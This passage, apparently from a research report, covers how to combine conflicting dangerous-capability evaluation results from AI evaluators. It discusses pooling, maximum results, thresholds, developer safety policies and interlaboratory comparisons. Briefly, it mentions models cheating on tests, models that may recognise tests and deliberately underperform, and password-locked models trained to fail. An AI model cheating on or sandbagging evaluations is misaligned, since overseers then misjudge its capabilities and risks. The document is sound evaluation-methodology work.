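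Random-effects pooling weights the two evaluators nearly equally and produces a much wider interval, from 0 to 69%. But the interval is centred on 30%, halfway between the pass rates from a weak attempt to elicit the capability and a strong one. Neither evaluator's set-up produces that pass rate, and an attacker with B's scaffold would do much better.

The wide interval can also disappear as more evaluators report. Suppose nine evaluators all use A's basic scaffold, make 1,600 attempts each and find 10%:

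| Results | Inverse-variance pooling | Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator at 10%, one at 50% | 10.9% (9.4–12.3%) | 30% (0–69%) |
| Nine evaluators at 10%, one at 50% | 10.1% (9.6–10.6%) | 10.7% (9.3–12.0%) |

When nine precise results agree, the estimate of τ falls from 28 percentage points to 2, and B again has little influence. But the eight extra evaluators have shown only that a basic scaffold reliably gives a poor result, which is no reason to doubt B's successes.

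### Taking the highest credible result

A safety decision could instead be based on the highest result that stands up to checking. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a mathematical model of testing around this idea. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each one can detect, and their estimate is the severity level of the highest-ranked test the AI system passes. They chose this over a median because evaluators want to find dangerous capabilities as early as possible.

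In their model, an AI system never passes a test beyond its true level, so the estimate can only be too low. If the tests detect dangers at a constant rate r per unit of severity, the chance of missing a system that is a distance d past a threshold is

e^(−rd)

With a rate of 1, evaluators would miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time. Doubling the rate would reduce this to 14%. Even the highest result may therefore understate the danger if too few tests are near the system's true level.

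Real pass rates also vary by chance, and this pushes the highest result upwards. Suppose every evaluator's true pass rate is 40%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points:

| Number of evaluators | Highest result, on average | Chance that at least one reports over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 44% | 7% |
| 10 | 48% | 21% |

The bias is larger for small tests. With a standard error of 15.5 points, typical of a test with ten attempts, the highest of ten results would be about 24 points too high.

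Mistakes are a more serious problem for the maximum than chance is. One faulty result can set the maximum by itself, whereas an average dilutes it. The highest of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came from counting cheating as success. A model that saw the test answers during training could also get the top score without having the capability.

A successful attack is easier to check than a failed one. Someone can read the record of a success, rerun the attack and see whether it works without cheating. Reading the record of a failure may reveal a broken tool, but it can't rule out that a better scaffold would have succeeded.

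#### Replication and shrinkage

The simplest correction for chance is to repeat the top evaluator's test and use only the second result. In the example with ten evaluators, the highest result averages 48%, but a rerun of that evaluator's test would average 40%, because the luck that raised the first result wouldn't carry over. The rerun should use new tasks in case the answers to the old ones have leaked, and a different grader in case the first one was wrong. It should keep the original scaffold and budget, since a failure with a weaker set-up wouldn't contradict the original result.

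Shrinkage, the partial pooling used in hierarchical models, needs no new test. It keeps only a fraction

τ² / (τ² + s²)

of the distance between the highest result and the random-effects average. With only A and B, the fraction is 0.97, so B's result moves from 50% to just 49%.

But shrinkage works badly when most evaluators have the same weakness. With nine evaluators at 10%, the fraction falls to 0.13 and B's estimate drops to 16%. A true pass rate of 16% would almost never produce 50 successes in 100 attempts. The method assumes that evaluators' true values follow a normal distribution, so it attributes most of the gap between one strong evaluator and nine weak ones to chance. An analyst should therefore use it only for evaluators with similar elicitation.

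#### Choosing the attacker first

The highest result can also be the wrong one to use, because an evaluator may have resources that the likely attackers lack. Anyone combining results should first say which attacker they have in mind. If that attacker would use A's basic scaffold, 10% is the relevant figure and A's precision is useful. If the attacker could build or copy B's scaffold, A's result should get little or no weight.

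OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes this approach. Its evaluations are meant to approximate what the attacker in its threat model (its account of who might cause harm, and how) could get the AI to do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. If it plans to let people download the model, the tests should include fine-tuning (further training), because attackers could fine-tune it too.

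METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on elicitation in seven of twelve developers' policies. Microsoft's policy, for example, called for extrapolating from the resources used in elicitation to those available to the attackers it considers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also says elicitation should match the capabilities of potential attackers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

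In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as selecting the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. If another evaluator had used those techniques, averaging the two results would have hidden the difference.

### When an average is the right number

An average is appropriate for estimating typical use, but the weights should then be the shares of users. If 90% of users have something like A's set-up and 10% have something like B's, the expected pass rate is

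0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

These weights don't depend on how many attempts A and B made. The same calculation could estimate how often a mixed group of attackers would succeed, as long as the skilled ones don't share their scaffolds with the rest.

Averages are also useful for comparing models under one protocol. If several institutes run the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget, weighting their results by precision reduces chance error, but not any error they share. An elicitation gap that is the same for two models cancels out of the difference between their scores.

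For the same reason, an average can track progress over time even if every score is too low, as long as the elicitation gap stays constant. Barnett and Thiergart tentatively suggest that future models may need less help from scaffolds. If so, the gap would shrink with each generation, and the average would rise faster than the models' true capabilities.

### Thresholds and the cost of being wrong

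The choice matters most when a result determines whether a developer has to act. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that an attacker could get to succeed more than 20% of the time. The pooled interval for A and B, 9.4% to 12.3%, is entirely below this threshold, so the model appears not to need the safeguards, but B's own interval, 40% to 60%, is entirely above it.

How cautious to be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means adding safeguards that weren't needed, and M the cost of a miss, which means leaving out safeguards that were. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold for the relevant attacker, the expected cost of doing nothing is pM and the expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − p)F. Adding them is cheaper when

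p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that B's result is both genuine and relevant should therefore still add them.

The pooled estimate would lead to the opposite decision. The threshold is 12 combined standard errors above 10.9%, so a reader who took the estimate at face value would put p at practically zero and reject the safeguards, even if a miss were a billion times as bad as a false alarm. The standard error accounts for luck in the attempts but not for the possibility that A's scaffold was poor, which matters far more here.

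Not every high result should stop a release. Safeguards can block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and if a false alarm did as much harm as a miss, p would have to be above 50% to justify acting. A third option is often to replicate B's test before deciding, which makes sense if the test is quick and the model isn't yet available to attackers. Agreement below the threshold isn't conclusive either, because all the evaluators could share an error, for example if the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

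### What developers' policies say about conflicting results

None of the current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seems to include an instruction to average evaluators' results or a formal rule for results that conflict. They leave the decision to the company's judgement, with different degrees of caution.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper investigation, including tests by outsiders. The group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and leadership decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, adds that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, B's 50% should be enough to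 trigger safeguards unless OpenAI could find a good reason to discount it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports treating all three GPT-5.6 models as having high capability in cybersecurity and biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says evaluations should be conservative because attackers may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does. It makes an exception for AI research, since Google doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at that than it does. The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level of capability. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, and may move the alert threshold if it judges the model still far away. The framework provides for reviewing external evaluations "as appropriate" but doesn't specify how much weight they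 get.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company publishes regular risk reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. When outsiders formally review a report, they must say publicly whether they disagree with its main claims and why. This keeps a disagreement visible, which a pooled number wouldn't. But Anthropic requires such a review only in certain cases, mainly when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

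Anthropic has also acted without settling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, so its response didn't depend entirely on that judgement.

Judgement has advantages over a fixed rule, since someone has to decide whether a high score reflects skilled elicitation or a leaked answer key, but it makes decisions hard to check. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI said its models couldn't solve such puzzles well enough to be dangerous, but it didn't say what score would have been enough.

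A numerical limit is easier to check, but it makes the choice between an average and a maximum matter more. According to METR's 2025 comparison, xAI's policy required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If nine testers got no answers and a tenth found a way to get answers to 40% of the questions, the plain average would be 4% and the model would pass. Any attacker who learned the tenth tester's method could get those answers.

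Outside evaluators have limited influence when they disagree with a developer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the EU code requires independent external evaluators unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the developer can't find any evaluators. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal processes.

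Developers rarely document publicly how they respond to outside findings of risk. Belfer Center researchers identified 179 outside findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Some companies may have responded privately. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of a larger group of 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

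## How could evaluators measure their own disagreement?

Evaluators mostly discover how much they disagree when someone compares reports that weren't designed for comparison. Measurement laboratories deliberately test how much they disagree by running interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organiser gives every laboratory a portion of the same material, each laboratory measures its portion several times, and the organiser compares the results.

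### How laboratories do it

The international standard ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how much results vary when every influence on them stays the same, as when one laboratory repeats a measurement within a short time. Reproducibility is how much they vary when those influences change, as they do between laboratories.

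The standard treats each result as the sum of an overall mean, a bias belonging to the laboratory, and a random error. If the biases and errors are independent, their variances add up:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

or, in symbols, s_R² = s_r² + s_L².

The scatter of each laboratory's own results gives s_r². Averages of n results still contain some chance error, with variance s_r²/n, so the organiser has to subtract it:

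s_L² = variance of the laboratories' averages − s_r²/n

*Results of an interlaboratory method performance study for the size determination* used an equivalent formula, with n = 3, for laboratories that measured silver nanoparticles in chicken meat. The researchers first excluded laboratories with consistently high bias or scatter, then removed any remaining outliers. This is reasonable in chemistry, where an outlying laboratory has probably made a mistake. AI evaluators should be more careful about excluding outliers, because an outlying lab may be the only one with good elicitation.

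Results can also drift within one laboratory. *Learning from microarray interlaboratory studies*, which concerns measurements of gene activity, calls this "intermediate precision" and gives the example of one participant measuring in two or more rounds. An AI evaluator's results could drift if its staff updated the scaffold between rounds.

### An equivalent for AI evaluators

ISO 5725 assumes that every laboratory measures exactly the same item. For AI, that requires a reference model that doesn't change. A downloadable model is the safest choice, because a company can update a hosted one without changing the model's name. Each evaluator would run the reference model on the same tasks several times.

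They should do this twice, once under a shared protocol and once with their own best elicitation. In this invented example, three evaluators run the whole task set three times under each condition:

| | Shared protocol | Own elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A's average pass rate | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Evaluator B's average pass rate | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Evaluator C's average pass rate | 0.48 | 0.60 |
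| Repeatability standard deviation, s_r | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Between-evaluator standard deviation, s_L | 0.028 | 0.150 |
| Reproducibility standard deviation, s_R | 0.034 | 0.151 |

The between-evaluator variance, s_L², is the τ² of earlier sections. Under the shared protocol, it comes from differences the protocol failed to control, such as hardware or a misconfigured tool. When evaluators use their own elicitation, it also includes their choices of prompts, scaffold and budget. Subtracting the shared-protocol variance from the own-elicitation variance gives 0.0216. If those choices are independent of the other differences, they alone would give pass rates a standard deviation of about 0.147.

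NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the network of government institutes behind the joint testing exercise, supports this design. It says evaluators should always score outputs comparably, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on their goal. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. To keep scores comparable, one grader should score everyone's runs in the second condition. The organiser could measure disagreement about scoring by having all the evaluators grade the same recorded runs, without running the model again.

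Evaluators who adjust their prompts to the test tasks can also get scores that don't generalise to other tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The organiser of a comparison could keep those final tasks secret until everyone had finished tuning. In the joint testing exercise, which had 119 tasks, this split would leave only about 24 to 36 for the final result, so a larger set would be better. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the absolute numbers more important.

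The number of evaluators limits how well the exercise can estimate their disagreement. With three evaluators, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If all ten members of the network took part, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

An estimate like that would help with models that only two or three evaluators have tested. An analyst could use it to set the prior for τ in a Bayesian analysis, replacing the arbitrary prior in earlier examples. But τ may differ between models, since a scaffold can suit one model better than another. The network would need several reference models and would have to replace them as AI improves, because evaluators would all get the same result from a model that fails or solves every task.

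### What a shared protocol can hide

If evaluators compared results only under the shared protocol, they would seem to agree closely, because the protocol removes the choices that cause their disagreement. In the example, s_L would be 0.028, and nobody would learn that their usual methods give results from 0.30 to 0.60.

A shared protocol can also give everyone the same bias, which doesn't change s_L. The wrong file name in the joint testing exercise could have caused such a bias.

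ISO 5725 treats this problem separately by distinguishing precision, how closely results agree with each other, from trueness, how closely their average agrees with an accepted reference value. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the part of the standard on the basic interlaboratory experiment, leaves trueness to another part. Chemists can often create a reference value by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample. AI evaluators have no equivalent, because nobody knows what pass rate perfect elicitation would achieve.

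An organiser could try to create a reference value by training a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. The reference value would be the model's pass rate with the password, and each evaluator would try to reach it without the password. This would directly test how well evaluators elicit a model's capabilities, though the trained failure may be easier or harder to overcome than the usual causes of underperformance.

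Checking against published scores can hide disagreement too. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's and investigating substantial discrepancies, which can expose a badly configured model. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when the results differ will tend to stop looking once they match. The evaluator's result then no longer provides independent evidence, and both organisations could be wrong. Schlamminger's colleague used a secret number to avoid this problem when they measured the gravitational constant. Evaluators could record their first result before looking at anyone else's, then publish it along with any later correction.

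### How much scaffolds change the results

No one has published a full comparison of this kind for dangerous capabilities, but there is now good evidence about scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. All but 936 come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. The rest come from Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks that accounts for the other 13 benchmarks. None of the nine main benchmarks was designed to test a dangerous capability.

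They split the variation in results into parts, much as ISO 5725 does, but with more sources of variation. In their statistical model, the log-odds of success are a sum of terms for the task, the AI model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The variance σ²_MA, for the pairing of model and scaffold, is large when particular models do unusually well with particular scaffolds. For a ranking of models averaged over n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability is

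σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a))

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_IM is the variance from tasks being harder for some models than for others, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the squared correlation between the models' scores and the scores they would get with unlimited tasks and scaffolds. The formula has no term for a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that wouldn't change the ranking.

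More tasks reduce the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but not σ²_MA/n_a. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a)

Hardy and colleagues estimated both numbers for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Reliability of model ranking | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 0.841 | 0.892 |
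| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Research on the web | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using websites | 0.148 | 0.153 |

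The largest gain from unlimited tasks is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, while the gain on Online-Mind2Web is only 0.005. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were far more reliable, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, so the benchmarks measure complete systems well, but they often can't establish how much of a system's success is due to the model.

The researchers also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree about the same models on the same tasks. With 1 meaning perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

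Across the nine benchmarks combined, pass rates varied about as much between scaffolds as between models, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78 in log-odds. An increase of either size would raise a pass rate from 50% to about 69%. The scaffold figure is again very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74. Scaffolds also affected which tasks a model solved, even when its overall score hardly changed.

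A good benchmark can have low reliability. If the models are nearly equal, σ²_M is small and they are hard to rank with any test. The estimates therefore apply to these models and scaffolds, and could change as new ones appear.

#### Rankings and thresholds

Safety policies usually depend on whether a model is above a threshold, not where it ranks. A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking but can push a model over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues separately calculated reliability with such shifts counted as error. The scores were less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, and for several benchmarks their reliability stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed. They concluded that these data can't provide reliable absolute scores. For dangerous capabilities, this result probably matters more than the one about rankings.

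### More attempts or another evaluator?

In the formula for rankings, doubling the number of scaffolds halves both σ²_MA/n_a and σ²_e/(n_i n_a). With the published estimates, this would raise the reliability for τ-bench Airline from 0.57 to between 0.67 and 0.73, while unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. For Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.15 to about 0.25, which no number of extra tasks could achieve.

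Using different kinds of tasks can also improve reliability. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would have cost $8,144 and given a reliability of about 0.71.

A similar argument applies to evaluators. If k evaluators each have a standard error of s, and their errors are independent, the variance of their average is (τ² + s²)/k. Unlimited further attempts would reduce this to τ²/k, while one more evaluator would reduce it to (τ² + s²)/(k + 1). The extra evaluator is better whenever

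s < τ/√k

Once three evaluators have each made enough attempts, adding a fourth who makes as many as the others reduces the error of the average more than any number of extra attempts by the first three. If τ, the standard deviation between evaluators, is 0.147, as in the scattered example, this happens when s, each evaluator's standard error, falls below 0.085. At a pass rate near 50%, that takes about 35 attempts per evaluator. If τ were 0.05, it would take about 300.

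This ignores the cost of getting another evaluator started, which includes arranging access to the model and building a scaffold. Suppose that costs as much as F attempts. For a fixed total budget, the variance is lowest when each evaluator makes

n = √(F × p(1 − p)) / τ

attempts. If F is 1,000 and p is 0.5, the best n is about 108 for a τ of 0.147 and 316 for a τ of 0.05. An organisation with money for more should recruit another evaluator instead.

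Applying results about scaffolds to evaluators is an inference, because evaluators that share a scaffold, as METR and UK AISI could through Inspect, can still differ in their graders, budgets and hosting companies. Hardy and colleagues didn't measure any of those differences separately. Their scaffolds also aren't a random sample, since most benchmarks contrast a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. More attempts can't remove differences between set-ups whatever these details are, but the details do affect τ, and how soon extra attempts stop being useful depends on τ.

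A single evaluator can easily get part of the benefit of using several evaluators by running several scaffolds, but its staff would probably still use the same grader and make the same mistakes. If the question is what a skilled attacker could do, evaluators shouldn't average their results, but another evaluator is still valuable because it might find an attack that works.

### What evaluators would have to publish

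Sound pooling requires more than an estimate and a standard error:

| Information | What an analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts on each task | Calculating how strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated, and modelling the counts directly |
| Exact model version, hosting company and safeguards | Confirming that everyone tested the same thing |
| Scaffold, prompts and tools | Explaining gaps, and grouping evaluators with similar elicitation |
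| Budget, including tokens and number of attempts | Separating a weak model from one that ran out of resources |
| Scoring rule, including how it treats cheating | Making sure the numbers describe the same quantity |
| Which tasks the evaluators have in common | Comparing results task by task, and linking evaluators who tested different models |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for much of the information evaluators would need to measure their disagreement. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, whether they developed it, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how they calculated the score. The format also has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, and an optional file for the results on each task. Software converts results from common testing tools, including Inspect, into this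 format. By May 2026, the public database had more than 200,000 results.

The database keeps conflicting results instead of choosing between them. For example, it has two scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Averaging them would give 56.3, which neither test produced. The gap came from different testing software, which someone had to work out afterwards.

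Batzner and colleagues require few fields so that contributing is easy. Contributors leave out unknown settings rather than filling in default values. This is sensible for collecting old results, but a record can meet the standard and still be useless for pooling. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could agree to require the fields in the table above.

NAAIMES asks for more detail, saying that average scores are insufficient on their own. It says evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model and any automated grader did, and record the code version and the settings they tried and rejected. But its guidance mostly asks evaluators to keep these records, not to publish them. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it doesn't fully cover evaluations of AI agents, which include most of the cyber tests discussed here. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice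 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

#### Keeping dangerous material secret

Some of this information could help an attacker. Test questions may contain instructions for making weapons, and a detailed account of elicitation can show others how to get the same results. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. According to UK AISI, participants at an earlier meeting of the network didn't settle what evaluators should share or how flexible report templates should be.

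ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, the evaluator should explain how it made and checked the data, and could add invented examples. To limit contamination, the institute proposes keeping some test questions private. It says that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, but that they still disagree about how much to withhold.

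Most of the data needed for pooling is less sensitive than the tasks themselves. Evaluators could replace task names with code numbers and share only the counts, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts at task 17. If that revealed too much, a trusted institute could collect the results for each task and publish only the correlations between evaluators. Three evaluators have three correlations, which are enough to calculate the standard error of their average. Scaffolds are harder to keep private, because an analyst has to see them to judge whose elicitation was better. The trusted institute would have to make that judgement and explain it in general terms.

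### Working from summaries alone

For now, readers usually have only an estimate and an interval from each evaluator. If the results clearly measure the same quantity, readers can convert them to the same scale, recover the standard errors from the intervals and calculate Q.

Q is usually too small when evaluators share tasks, so a small Q is weak evidence that they agree. A large Q is still good evidence of disagreement.

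The chance error of a plain average can't be larger than the average of the evaluators' standard errors. If each of three evaluators has a standard error of 0.03, the combined error is 0.017 when their errors are independent and 0.03 when they are identical. If nobody knows whether the evaluators shared tasks, 0.03 is the safer figure to report.

Neither figure includes differences between the evaluators' true values, and two or three results can't measure those well. A reader can instead try several values of τ. Suppose two evaluators both report a pass rate of 0.45, with independent standard errors of 0.03:

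| Assumed τ | 95% interval for the average across similar evaluators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 to 0.66 |

The two results agree perfectly, so the reader can't use them to choose a row. An interlaboratory comparison on a similar model and similar tasks could provide a basis for choosing. Without one, the reader can still check whether a conclusion holds in every row. The conclusion that the average is below 0.70 holds in every row, but the conclusion that it is below 0.50 holds only in the first.
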